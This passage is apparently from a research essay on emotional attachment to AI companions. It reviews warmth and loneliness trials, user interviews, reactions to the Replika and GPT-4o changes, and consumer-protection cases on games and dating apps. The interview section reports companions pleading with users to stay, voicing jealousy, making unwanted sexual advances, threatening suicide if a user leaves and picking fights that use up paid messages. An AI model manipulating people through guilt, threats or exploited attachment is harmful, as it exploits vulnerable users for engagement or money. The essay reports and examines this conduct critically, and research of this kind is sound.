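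The main trial took place in spring 2025 with a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the population in age, gender and race. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed their emotional lives and the rest UK politics. Only half had a model with notes on their earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm versions with the two reserved ones.

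| Outcome | Warm minus reserved |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Relying on the AI for problems and advice | +2.7 points |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Belief that AI is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 points |
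| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Warmth therefore increased attachment. The increases were modest, but hard to dismiss in a trial of this size. Warmth had no detectable effect on wellbeing. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model, but that advantage shrank over the month.

Attachment peaked at a warmth level of λ = 0.5 and fell at the highest level, where users seemed to find the model too warm. The team estimated that the median AI model released in 2025 behaved like a model at λ = 0.28, so an ordinary chatbot may already be fairly close to the level that creates the strongest attachment.

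The appeal of warmth also faded. Users found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. But sadness about the end of each week's conversations grew, particularly in the final week. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which researchers also study in addiction. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. One extra person fell into this group for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a reserved one, or for every 11 when they also discussed their emotions.

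The paper calls this a signal of dependency, but it isn't enough to show emotional dependence. Even a slight rise or fall was enough to place someone in that group, and nobody had to show harm to the rest of their life or a failed attempt to cut down. Some of the sadness in the final week could also have come from losing an enjoyable, paid routine. But pay can't explain the difference between the warm and reserved versions, since everyone earned the same.

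Two of the results bear on how companies might use attachment. First, participants easily noticed whether the model remembered them, but over four weeks this mostly left their attachment unchanged. A year of shared history may still matter to users deciding whether to switch apps. Second, a month with a warm model made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI has feelings, while a single conversation did not. Users may find a product's pleas harder to refuse if it obscures the fact that software produces them.

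At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to their AI and finishing at once. Although a goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, 44% chose it. Of those who said goodbye to the most reserved version, 16% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A cold farewell is apparently unpleasant too, so a company that removes pleading doesn't need to remove warmth.

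Kirk and colleagues varied the warmth that builds attachment, and De Freitas and colleagues varied the companion's plea for the user to stay. Neither experiment combined the two.

### Loneliness over minutes and weeks

The main argument for paying for a companion is that it relieves loneliness, and experiments support this in the short term. According to De Freitas, who summarises this research and carried out some of it, a conversation with a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. Feeling heard seemed to explain most of the benefit. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after their daily conversations, but the relief did not build up from one day to the next.

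Temporary relief can still be worth buying, as with a painkiller, but it also gives the user a reason to keep coming back. A chatbot's value also depends on the alternatives. In another experiment that De Freitas describes, people who texted every day with a randomly chosen human became less lonely than people who texted with a chatbot. The human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

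OpenAI and MIT ran one of the larger trials of longer-term chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three modes of chatting and one of three conversation tasks, and tracked four outcomes, including problematic use.

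This design can show whether one way of using ChatGPT is worse for people than another, but not whether they would be better or worse off without it, because everyone used it. Participants also decided how long to chat beyond five minutes, so comparing heavy and light users within the trial has the same problem as a survey, since people who already feel lonely may choose to chat for longer.

In a November 2026 experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States from using more than thirty AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally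 have asked an AI.

The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the experiment ended, at 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on broader wellbeing. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight, so their expectations may have influenced their answers.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and practical questions, and a fifth had never used it socially. They seem to have lost small human contacts that AI replaced. Someone who relies on a companion every night might respond quite differently to two weeks without it, perhaps by ringing a friend or perhaps only by grieving. The result is compatible with the experiments on short-term relief, because an app can make an evening less lonely and still replace contact that would have helped more over a month.

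### Experiments with money

None of these experiments measured what attached users spend. Kirk and colleagues came closest when they asked 297 people in a preliminary study how much they would pay, from nothing to £30, for a month's access to the model. The question was hypothetical, and participants had only just met the version they were pricing. In the four-week trial, participants also had weekly discussions with the AI about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. These discussions involved real money and a growing relationship, but the researchers are reporting the results separately, and any donations would go to charity rather than to the company that runs the character.

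Other experiments have measured whether people give real money after talking to a stranger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people talked to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or an experienced charity canvasser and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI donated more, by a margin of 14.7% of the bonus. The researchers had told the model to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so the result shows the effect of information rather than affection.

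Conversation doesn't always change what people do with their money, however. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed behaviour in decisions with real incentives. In one task, participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity.

A trial could combine these methods. After a month with a warm or reserved model, participants could spend some of their own earnings on another month. Half would see a plain offer, and half would see the character plead. Suppose 10% of the reserved group bought after the plain offer and 12% after the plea, compared with 20% and 30% of the warm group. Warmth alone would have raised the purchase rate by 10 percentage points. The plea would have added 2 points in the reserved group and 10 in the warm group, which is what the theory of attachment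 and caregiving predicts. Offering a refund a week later, in a message without the character, would help show how many buyers still wanted the purchase.

A trial in which researchers encourage people to bond with an AI companion and then use that bond to sell them something would be hard to justify ethically. The researchers could keep the sums small and return the money at the end. But people may give in to a plea more easily when it costs them £5 than £20 every month, so even a successful trial would leave some doubt about whether its results apply to real subscriptions.

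## Users' diaries, complaints and reactions to app changes

Most people in these experiments had only just met the character they were talking to. Evidence about longer relationships comes mainly from interviews with users, their saved chats, and the posts they write when a company changes or closes a companion. These accounts can show what companions do once a bond has formed, and sometimes what the user paid.

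### Sixteen relationships

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared chat excerpts in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation or a task they had worked on with the AI.

Chen and Hiniker sort the companions' behaviour into three groups. In the first, manufactured intimacy, companions pushed the relationship forward, took the user's side and acted as if they lived in the user's world. One recommended a restaurant near the place a participant was visiting and said he had eaten there on a business trip. She found the restaurant, knew he had made up the trip, and still felt less lonely.

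The second group, fostered co-dependency, covers displays of need, promises to always be available, and the follow-up questions that ended nearly every message. The third, violated boundaries, covers jealousy, unwanted sexual advances and arguments that the companion started.

The clearest example of solicited care comes from a 20-year-old woman who used Maoxiang, a Chinese companion app. Each morning she told her companion that she loved him, and he would ask "over and over" whether she meant it or was only there because he met some need of hers. He kept doubting her even as she swore that she did love him. She suspected that the platform had him send unprompted messages partly to get her to chat. But she also thought he might need company more than she did, so she still felt responsible for him.

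Another participant told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that his tiredness had made it wonder whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, and the conversation moved from his tiredness to the fears the companion had expressed.

Such appeals did not always stop people from leaving. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app after an exam said that the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything", but she still ended the relationship. A woman on Character.AI wanted to leave a possessive companion, which replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." The threat made her afraid to try another AI relationship.

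Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions are designed to hold on to their users. Interviews and chats can't establish that, because they record what a companion wrote but not who decided that it should write it. For example, another user had written the character who threatened suicide, basing him on a figure from a book who had a mental illness. OpenAI did not build ChatGPT mainly as a companion, so its request for reassurance may have come from the model's training or from the role the participant had given it.

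Five of the 16 had formed their relationship with a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, and four of them were still in it. A sixth used Grok, which also offers companion characters. One man sent his ChatGPT companion photos of the terrible staff meals at his job, and she replied that she wished she could cook for him. He said they both knew she was virtual, yet he felt "deeply, deeply moved". The reply expressed longing but did not ask him to stay or buy anything.

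*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a 2025 study, combines 15 interviews with an analysis of Reddit posts. It reports that companions gave people emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations, but also carried risks of over-reliance and withdrawal.

### Replika's change in 2023

In February 2023, after action by Italy's data protection authority, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app without warning. Only paying subscribers had access to the feature, but free users also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. The company changed the product for everyone at once and no user chose the change, so researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare users before and after.

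De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues examined users' reactions to a Replika update in a study that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. Their 2024 working paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compares 12,793 posts on Replika's Reddit forums from January and February 2023.

| Reddit posts about Replika | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
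| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose from about a quarter of the total to 38% and remained unusually common for nearly a month. No similar shift occurred in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor routine complaints about updates explain the rise. But the number of posts per day also quadrupled after the change. Some probably came from people who had not posted while they were content, so the comparison partly reflects who was posting.

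Software classified the emotion in each post. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labelled as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion. The automated counts are therefore rough, but many users were clearly describing a loss.

People also get upset when a useful product disappears, so the team asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing several things for good. On a 100-point scale of how much they expected to mourn each loss, Replika scored 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Replika also scored higher than a favourite app, game character, voice assistant or car. But the users expected to be about equally disappointed by losing Replika or a favourite app, which both scored about 75 for disappointment.

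These ratings are predictions about an imagined loss. The participants were also committed users, since the team recruited through Replika's official forums with the help of its chief executive, and about half saw their Replika as a partner. Distress at separation is one marker of attachment, so the answers are good evidence that some people become strongly attached. They don't establish emotional dependence, because someone can grieve deeply for a pet without having relied on it in a harmful way.

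In March 2023, Luka let users who had joined before the change return to the earlier version. Researchers later tested this remedy by asking 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update that made their companion cold. Average expected mourning was 51 when users could not restore the old version and 39 when they could, compared with 8 when nothing had changed and the company made no such offer. The option to restore therefore helped only partly, but attached users value it, and a company could charge for it.

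### GPT-4o and its replacement

An upgrade can hurt users too. In another of the team's experiments, people imagined that their companion could now talk to thousands of users at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. They agreed that it was more capable, but expected mourning was 40, compared with 14 for an unchanged companion.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred the old model's "conversational style and warmth".

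Not all the protesters were grieving. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user said a companion called Rui could not survive the switch: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another called the removal a huge blow to a creative business.

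The reaction to Replika's change seems to have been more like bereavement. The published mourning study compared the two events, and De Freitas reports that Replika users expressed more sadness and more often described losing their companion's persona entirely. After both changes, posts by people who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure more often showed signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version.

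Free users could use GPT-4o before August, but those who had grown attached to it then had to subscribe to keep using it. This fits the earlier argument that a company can charge more once a bond has formed, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI set out to do so. Keeping an old model running costs money, and there are no public figures on how many people subscribed to get it back. Some who did may have thought it was worth the fee.

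Subscribers did not get a stable companion either. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI had described GPT-5 as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. That gave it a reason to move emotional conversations to another model, but some users wanted GPT-4o most for those conversations.

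On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that their feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The percentage understates demand, because most ChatGPT users don't pay and so could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI retired one of the replacements, GPT-5.1, on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

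This time the protests did not bring GPT-4o back to ChatGPT. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the model's retirement. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping the model. Of those, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% included the complaint that nothing else was an adequate substitute. Few posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

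### Chinese companions close

In China, several large providers restricted or withdrew user-created companions before national rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 89 posts on the social platform RedNote about the withdrawals, and more than 3,400 comments and replies.

Providers differed in how much notice they gave, whether old chats remained accessible and whether users had time to export them. Other companion services kept running with adjustments. Users compared these arrangements to work out whether the government or their own provider was to blame. Some thought the services still running proved the closures were avoidable, while others pointed out that those services might have different functions or safeguards.

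To save their companions, some people moved to another app, and some tried to rebuild the character on their own computers, which took equipment and skills that many did not have. They shared instructions and helped one another. But saved conversations did not always restore the shared memories or the familiar way of talking, and users judged whether they had the same companion partly by how it spoke and behaved towards them.

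Lai summarises research by Jaime Banks on the shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app. Banks found that some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, while those who thought it belonged to the app grieved as if it had died.

A company that closes a service earns nothing from its users' grief. But the difficulty of moving a companion supports the earlier argument that a rival's product is a poor substitute, at least for people attached enough to attempt a rescue. The RedNote posts do not show how much they would have paid.

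Companion relationships could end better, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five Reddit communities, reported that no major platform had deliberately designed a way for them to end.

### What users say about paying

A 23-year-old woman in Chen and Hiniker's study gave the most direct testimony linking a companion's behaviour to a charge. Her companion on the app BIMOBIMO would get angry during arguments and block her, and she then had to win him back. The app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day. Arguments used these up "really fast", she said, "and then you have to pay for more."

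This comes close to the definition of exploitation. The character's anger creates a need for repair, the user repairs the relationship by sending messages, and the company charges for messages beyond the limit. A subscription with unlimited messages would remove the link between arguments and charges, even if the character were just as quarrelsome. But her account omits how much she paid and whether she regretted it. It also can't show whether the company encouraged arguments or simply charged for the extra messages when the model started them. She was still in the relationship at the time of the study.

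Another participant, a 20-year-old autistic man who used the apps Kindroid and Xoul, said of his spending, "I really do think the $40 is worth it." He said his companion helped his mental health, partly because it told him that its own family had also seemed to hate its autism. The companion had no family, but he valued the feeling that they could relate to each other. He considered the money well spent, which counts against calling the payment exploitative.

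The same man had also tried to leave Kindroid but didn't stick to it. He described how the characters' faces and mouths moved when they talked, and said his reaction was "oh god, I need to get back on Kindroid." One failed attempt to quit may be a sign of emotional dependence, though he might also have changed his mind because he missed something he enjoyed. In a spending record, he would have looked like a satisfied customer who kept paying.

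Complaints after sudden changes are mostly about losing something users had paid for and still wanted, rather than regret at giving in to a pleading character. The word "refund" appeared in 321 posts after Replika removed erotic role-play, but a post could mention refunds without its author having asked for one. Most of those who did want their money back had paid for a feature that the company then took away. One #keep4o post made the same kind of complaint: "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel."

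Refund demands are an uncertain measure of exploitation. Many users can demand refunds after a company breaks a promise, even if they approved of every payment when they made it. A company that quietly uses guilt to keep subscribers may get few such demands, because people who renew believe they chose to.

### Who posts and who volunteers

A small study is well suited to finding out whether a practice exists. Suppose that 10% of users have met a certain behaviour. The chance that at least one person in a random sample of 16 has met it is:

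*1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%*

The same study is poorly suited to measuring how common the behaviour is. One of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants described a suicide threat. Even if the sample had been random, that result would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 30%.

Chen and Hiniker advertised on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and wrote directly to some people who had posted about their relationships, so the sample was not random. People with a dramatic story are more likely to post about it and may be more willing to discuss it for an hour. People who got bored with a companion after a week had no relationship to report. Participants also chose which chats to share, so we don't know how frequent the arguments were.

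People who post about an app may not be typical of its users, and collecting thousands of posts makes an estimate more precise without correcting for that. About 3,800 people wrote the Replika posts, while De Freitas puts the app's users at 2.5 million. The #keep4o figures also count posts rather than people. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and the 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection averaged almost ten posts each, so a few persistent campaigners could strongly affect the percentages. Someone who posts under a hashtag to get a model restored also has a reason to describe the loss vividly, even if the grief is real.

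There is still little research on the loss of AI companions. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, screened 977 publications and found 14 studies that met their criteria, which included free access to the full text. Most accounts of anxiety or withdrawal in those studies came from users' own writing or interviews rather than clinical diagnoses. Some studies also described users who turned back towards human relationships after a disruption.

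Users who stop using an app and feel fine are easy to miss because they have little reason to write about it. People who keep paying out of guilt may be missing too, because to complain they would have to recognise the pressure and admit in public that they had felt sorry for a piece of software.

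## What regulators did about virtual pets, random draws and earlier relationship products

People who keep paying out of guilt rarely complain, so regulators have acted mainly on things they could see, such as a price, a "join now" button or the odds of a random draw. In a few cases they also objected to a character's emotional appeal. None of these cases involved an AI companion, but regulators could use several of the same laws against one that pleads with its users.

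### The laws they used

Laws against deception forbid claims and omissions that mislead people about something relevant to a purchase. They work well against hidden odds in random draws, but less well against a companion's plea to stay, because the user may know that software wrote it. US law also bans unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

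British and EU law also ban aggressive practices. *Children’s Online Games*, a 2013 report by the UK's consumer regulator at the time, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), explains the test. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, and is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means using a position of power over someone to pressure them, with or without threats, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. If a product targets children, the "average consumer" is an average child.

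This test comes closest to describing exploited attachment. But a regulator would have to argue that a user's affection for a character gives the company a position of power, and none of the cases below settled whether it does.

A narrower rule forbids advertisers from directly telling children to buy something or to pester their parents for it. The rule is easy to apply because the regulator doesn't have to show that any child felt pressured. Gambling law covers games where people stake money on chance to win a prize, though countries disagree about whether the prize must be worth money. In the United States, the children's privacy law COPPA requires online services for children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13.

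| Case | Practice attacked | Legal basis | Remedy and penalty | Character's emotional appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK children's games, 2013–14 | Unclear costs, pressure on children to pay | Misleading and aggressive practices | Principles for the industry; no fine | Yes |
| Moshi Monsters and Bin Weevils, 2015 | Commands to children to buy membership | UK advertising code | Order to change the wording; no fine | Partly, in Moshi Monsters |
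| Complete gacha in Japan, 2012 | Prizes for completing a randomly drawn set | Law on prizes offered with purchases | Companies dropped the practice; no fine | No |
| Loot boxes in Belgium, 2018 | Paid random draws without a licence | Gambling law | Ban, with possible fines of up to €800,000 | No |
| Genshin Impact, 2025 | Misleading odds and costs, use of children's data | Deception, unfairness, children's privacy | Parental consent and disclosure; $20 million | No |
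| Star Stable Online, 2025 | Direct appeals to children, pressure to buy | EU consumer law | Request for commitments; no fine at that stage | Unclear |
| Match Group, 2025 | Notices of romantic interest, unclear terms, difficult cancellation | Deception, unfairness, subscription law | Clearer terms, easier cancellation; $14 million | From apparent people, not characters |

### A hungry seagull

In 2013, the OFT examined 38 web and app games likely to appeal to children and received about 200 submissions, roughly 160 of them from parents. Some of the games implied that players who did not buy something would let down other players or characters. The OFT considered children more susceptible to this than adults, and younger children most of all.

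The regulator responded with eight principles and finalised them in 2014 as *The OFT's Principles for online and app-based games*. Principle 6 covers aggressive practices and anything else that could exploit a child's inexperience, vulnerability or credulity. The OFT illustrated it with an invented game about looking after a seagull.

In the version likely to break the law, the game tells the child that the seagull is hungry and will be unhappy unless he gets ice cream. The child has run out and can only keep him happy by buying more. In the acceptable version, the seagull is just as hungry, but he also eats sardines, which the child can easily earn in the game. Ice cream is still on sale as an extra.

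The OFT therefore accepted that a virtual pet could have needs, but objected to a game that made payment the only way to meet them. This distinction is useful because it lets players enjoy caring for the pet without paying.

The OFT's example concerns a need that is likely to require a payment, so it does not clearly cover a pet whose food a child can unlock only by watching an advertisement, as in one of the apps that Krahl and colleagues audited. The law on aggressive practices also protects adults, but the OFT gave no example of an adult who pays because a character seems unhappy.

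The principles set out the regulator's view of existing law and created no new offence. Companies had until 1 April 2014 to comply, after which they risked enforcement action. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took over the OFT's consumer work on the same date.

### "The Super Moshis need YOU"

The CMA referred three children's games to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the UK advertising code. The ASA upheld two of the complaints on 26 August 2015, and the third game went to Spain's advertising self-regulator, according to a CMA press release (2015).

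In Moshi Monsters, children cared for a virtual creature, and paid members received extra missions and areas to explore. Some messages told children to "JOIN NOW", with only a small "x" for closing the box. The membership page said that "The Super Moshis need YOU" and that members were "going to be super popular". The ASA found that these phrases pressured young players to subscribe. Among these cases, this is the clearest ruling against a simulated need, although the ASA treated the need as one element of a direct exhortation to buy. It told the developer, Mind Candy, not to use the advert again in that form and to avoid "JOIN NOW" in future.

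The complaint about Bin Weevils concerned only the game's wording. A child who tried to get a pet saw the message "ADOPT THE PERFECT BIN PET! JOIN NOW", and the ASA ruled that both sentences were commands to buy a membership, which broke the rule whether or not a pet looked sad. The ASA also objected to "DOSH Top Up", a label on a link for buying the game's currency.

The ASA reached the opposite decision on Littlest Pet Shop, an app about collecting and caring for pets, after a parent complained. It accepted that children were likely to be frustrated as free play became more limited, and that most pets and houses cost more of the premium currency, "bling", than children were given at the start. But a child who ran out of bling saw a neutral notice offering "Go back to playing" and "Buy Bling with real money", which the ASA considered a way to make a purchase, not an instruction to do so.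 Children could also feed a pet with a free biscuit, much like the seagull's sardines.

The rule on exhortation therefore depends largely on how an offer is worded. CAP, the committee that writes the advertising code, advises marketers not to phrase invitations to purchase as commands. A company can follow that advice and still show a crying pet beside the price. A regulator would need the broader law on aggressive practices to stop this.

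The sanctions were also mild. Mind Candy told the ASA that it had already changed the wording, but the ASA later named it a "non-compliant online advertiser" for failing to respond to or act on the ruling. The company replied, in GamesIndustry.biz's *Mind Candy branded non-compliant by ASA for "direct exhortations to children"*, that it was now fixing the problems and would never knowingly ignore the ASA. A company that values its reputation with parents may dislike such a notice, but a less well-known developer could probably ignore it.

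### Bans on random draws

Japan acted against one form of gacha before most of these games existed. In complete gacha, a player who collected every item in a randomly drawn set received a special prize. If a set has ten equally likely items, the average number of draws needed to finish it is:

*10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29*

The last item of a set of ten takes ten draws on average, about a third of the total. A player who has nine may feel too close to stop, even though the most expensive item is still to come.

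In May 2012, Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency announced that complete gacha broke an existing ban on "card matching", which barred companies from offering prizes for completing a set of randomly packaged cards. The largest mobile-game platforms had already promised to drop complete gacha. Ordinary gacha remained legal, so companies could still sell random draws for a character that players loved.

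Belgium went much further in 2018, when its Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes in games including Overwatch and FIFA 18 were gambling, because players staked money on chance and could win or lose. Belgian law does not require the prize to be exchangeable for cash. Companies without a gambling licence risked fines of up to €800,000 and their managers up to five years in prison, with double the penalties if minors were involved. Some firms complied, including Nintendo, which withdrew Animal Crossing: Pocket Camp, a game about befriending animals, from Belgium in 2019.

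In May 2022, the legal researcher Leon Xiao checked how well Belgium's ban was working by looking for paid loot boxes in the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games. He found them in 82. Those games attract much of the spending, so this was a serious failure of enforcement, even if smaller games complied more often. Companies that obeyed the law also gave up revenue while their competitors kept selling loot boxes.

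Xiao and colleagues found better compliance with a less demanding rule, China's requirement that games publish the odds of their random draws. Of the popular Chinese games with loot boxes, 95.6% did so. In the UK, where disclosure was left to industry self-regulation, 64% did. Only one of the 75 UK games with loot boxes displayed the odds automatically on the purchase screen. Players had to look for the odds in the other games that published them.

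The difference suggests that a legal duty works better than a voluntary one, although China and the UK differ in many other ways. Belgium's experience suggests that a severe penalty achieves little if companies don't expect anyone to check. An inspector can find a loot box by playing a game for an hour or two. Pleas from an AI companion are harder to police, because an inspector would have to repeat the same goodbye many times to see how often the companion pleads.

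Publishing the odds also does little about attachment. A player who is devoted to a character may know the odds and pay anyway.

### Genshin Impact

In January 2025, Cognosphere, which publishes Genshin Impact under the name HoYoverse, agreed to pay $20 million to settle a case that the US Department of Justice brought for the FTC. The complaint accused the company of misleading players about their chances of winning five-star characters and the likely cost. Before making a draw, players had to convert dollars into one virtual currency and then exchange that for another, at rates that made the real price hard to work out. Some children had spent hundreds or thousands of dollars.

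The complaint also accused the company of unfairly marketing loot boxes to children and teenagers, and of collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. All five commissioners voted to refer the case, but two dissented from three of its five counts. The company settled but disputed many of the allegations, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Genshin Impact maker fined $20m over ‘deceptive’ loot boxes*.

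The order requires a parent's consent before anyone under 16 can buy a loot box. The company must disclose the odds and exchange rates, and it can't sell draws for virtual currency unless players can also buy them directly with real money. It must also delete data it previously collected from children under 13 unless their parents agree to let it keep the data.

The FTC treated the characters' appeal mainly as a lure. It wrote in its business guidance that the game enticed people to spend money on a chance to win "prized characters", but it objected to the obscured odds and cost. In its press release, it attributed the five-star heroes' desirability to their powers and did not discuss affection for them. The announced terms do not stop the company from using a story to make players fond of a character and then offering that character for three weeks.

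The penalty was also small, at most 0.5% of what the game had taken in worldwide by 2023. The restrictions on sales to children could cost the company more than the penalty, depending on how many of its buyers are under 16 and how well it checks their ages.

### Star Stable and the price of a virtual horse

Two months later, European consumer authorities opened a case against Star Stable Online, a Swedish game in which players ride and look after horses. The Norwegian Consumer Authority said the case followed a complaint from the Swedish Consumers' Association. Insider Gaming's *European Commission Targets Exploitive Virtual In-Game Currency Practices* reported that the authorities objected to direct appeals to children in advertisements and to techniques that pressured them to buy. Agence Europe reported that the company had one month to respond and propose commitments. The announcement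 didn't single out the horses' needs, so it is unclear whether the authorities objected to any emotional appeal from the animals.

The same network of authorities, the CPC Network, also published guidance for the whole industry. *Key Principles on Virtual Currencies* (2025) treats a purchase with in-game currency bought for real money as subject to consumer law, just like a purchase in euros. Companies should therefore show clear prices, avoid forcing players to buy more currency than they need, and respect the right to withdraw from a purchase.

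The games industry disputes the legal basis for this. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the industry's trade bodies argue that the coins are themselves digital content, so the purchase happens when the player buys them, and exchanging them for a horse is part of the game. The authorities regard the coins as a digital representation of value, so choosing the horse is another purchase. If the authorities are right, an AI companion app that sells gifts for in-app currency should show a gift's price in euros when the user is deciding whether to please the character with it.

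The principles represent the authorities' shared position, and only a court can settle the dispute. A clear price would help someone who did not realise how much they were spending, but not someone who knows a gift costs €8 and buys it because the character seems hurt.

### Notices from a possible admirer

The FTC's case against Match Group, the owner of Match.com, is the closest of these precedents to a companion that asks for money. Free users of the dating site received notices that someone was interested in them, but had to subscribe to find out who. Chen and Hiniker call this a "fake love" practice. It resembles Replika's blurred selfie, which users also had to pay to see clearly.

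In its 2019 lawsuit, the FTC alleged that Match had sent such notices about accounts it already suspected of being fraudulent. The FTC counted 499,691 subscriptions that people bought within 24 hours of receiving one, over about two years. Some of those people would have subscribed anyway, so the figure does not measure how many sales the notices caused. It is still much better evidence than any regulator has published about a companion's plea, because it comes from the company's own records and links an emotional message to a payment.

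No court ruled that the notices were illegal. In 2022, a federal judge dismissed the claims about them because US law generally protects websites from liability for content written by their users. The case continued over other practices, including the conditions attached to a six-month guarantee and a difficult cancellation process. Match settled in August 2025 for $14 million and accepted a permanent order that requires clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation.

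A companion company would probably find the same defence harder to use, because its own model writes the messages. But the FTC's argument against Match also relied on a false impression that a real person might be waiting. A clearly labelled companion doesn't create that impression, so the regulator would have to argue unfairness instead.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a broader set of rules, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. Before it becomes law, the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it entered into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

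The proposal would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also let the Commission investigate widespread violations itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for MiniMax, based on its 2025 revenue, would be about $4.7 million.

Several of the rules build on the earlier cases. Games would have to show the real-money price of items sold for paid virtual currency, and that currency would be turned off for minors until a parent approved it. Petrov's *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (2026) explains that games could not sell loot boxes or pay-to-win items to players under 18. He thinks the biggest open question is how many games would count as aimed at minors. Two trade bodies called the restrictions "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate", according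 to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). Adults who spend heavily on gacha characters would see clearer prices but could still buy draws.

The Commission also wants to regulate products that take up too much of people's time. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the new measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. Counting lost time matters for AI companions because a companion's plea can take up an hour of a user's time even if the user spends no money.

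A leaked draft of the EU proposal would have required companies to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use. It also covered AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong conversations, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). An off switch would help users who already want to cut down, but someone who feels responsible for a companion may be reluctant to use it. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) similarly argues that the published proposal leaves too much of the work to users.

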